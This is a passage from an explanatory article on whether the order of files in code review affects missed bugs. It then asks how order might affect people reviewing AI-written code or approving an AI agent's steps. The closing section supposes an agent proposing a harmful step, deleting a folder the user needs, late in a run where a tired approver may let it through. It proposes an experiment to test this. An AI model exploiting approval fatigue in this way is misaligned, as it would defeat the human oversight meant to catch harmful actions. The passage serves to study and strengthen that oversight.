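*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 756,814 files from 330,343 past pull requests and found only a small association between a file's position and later bugs. A file counted as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. The share of files with a hidden bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th.

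The size of the pull request could explain some of this difference. Only large pull requests have a 30th file, and more than 59% of the files in pull requests with over 20 files had a hidden bug. The measure is also crude, because the researchers identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and the bug might not have existed at the time of the earlier review. If many of the supposed bugs are unrelated to the review, they will make any real effect of position look smaller. The study used past records and did not measure reviewing time.

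Reviewers can also ignore the order on the screen. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often starting with the largest changes, the files most closely related to the description, or the tests. In their own earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% were either concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs or unsure whether it might.

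A tool could instead put the files most likely to contain bugs first. Suppose reviewers find 57% of bugs in the first file and 40% in the last, as in Fregnan's experiment. If each bug were equally likely to be in either place, they would find about 48%. If the tool put the file with the bug first 70% of the time and last 30%, they would find about 52% (0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 40%). They would still find only 40% of the bugs in files the tool put last.

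### Code and actions proposed by AI

The code review studies did not compare different orders for reviewing AI-written code, and they did not involve AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and may ask a person to approve each one. It is unclear whether anyone has tested how order affects people who review AI-written code or an agent's steps.

The results for ordinary pull requests may apply to AI-written code, since the reviewer sees the same kind of list. But her task may differ enough to matter, because with a colleague's code she can often ask him why he made a change and may know what mistakes he tends to make. An AI can also produce large changes quickly, and Rahman and colleagues found that the odds of a file receiving any comment fell by 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request.

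An agent's steps are less like a list of files, which a tool can show in any order, because the agent often has to finish one step before it can propose the next. A person who approves 19 harmless steps may expect the 20th to be harmless too, as in the low-prevalence effect. She may also be reluctant to reject a late step because that would waste the earlier work. But she knows more about the task by then, which could help her notice a step that doesn't fit.

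An experiment could use tasks whose steps don't depend on each other, such as organising 20 separate folders. Researchers could place the same harmful step, such as deleting a folder the user needs, 2nd for some people and 19th for others, and give half of each group a time limit. They could test whether people approve the harmful step more often when it comes late, and whether a time limit makes the difference larger.
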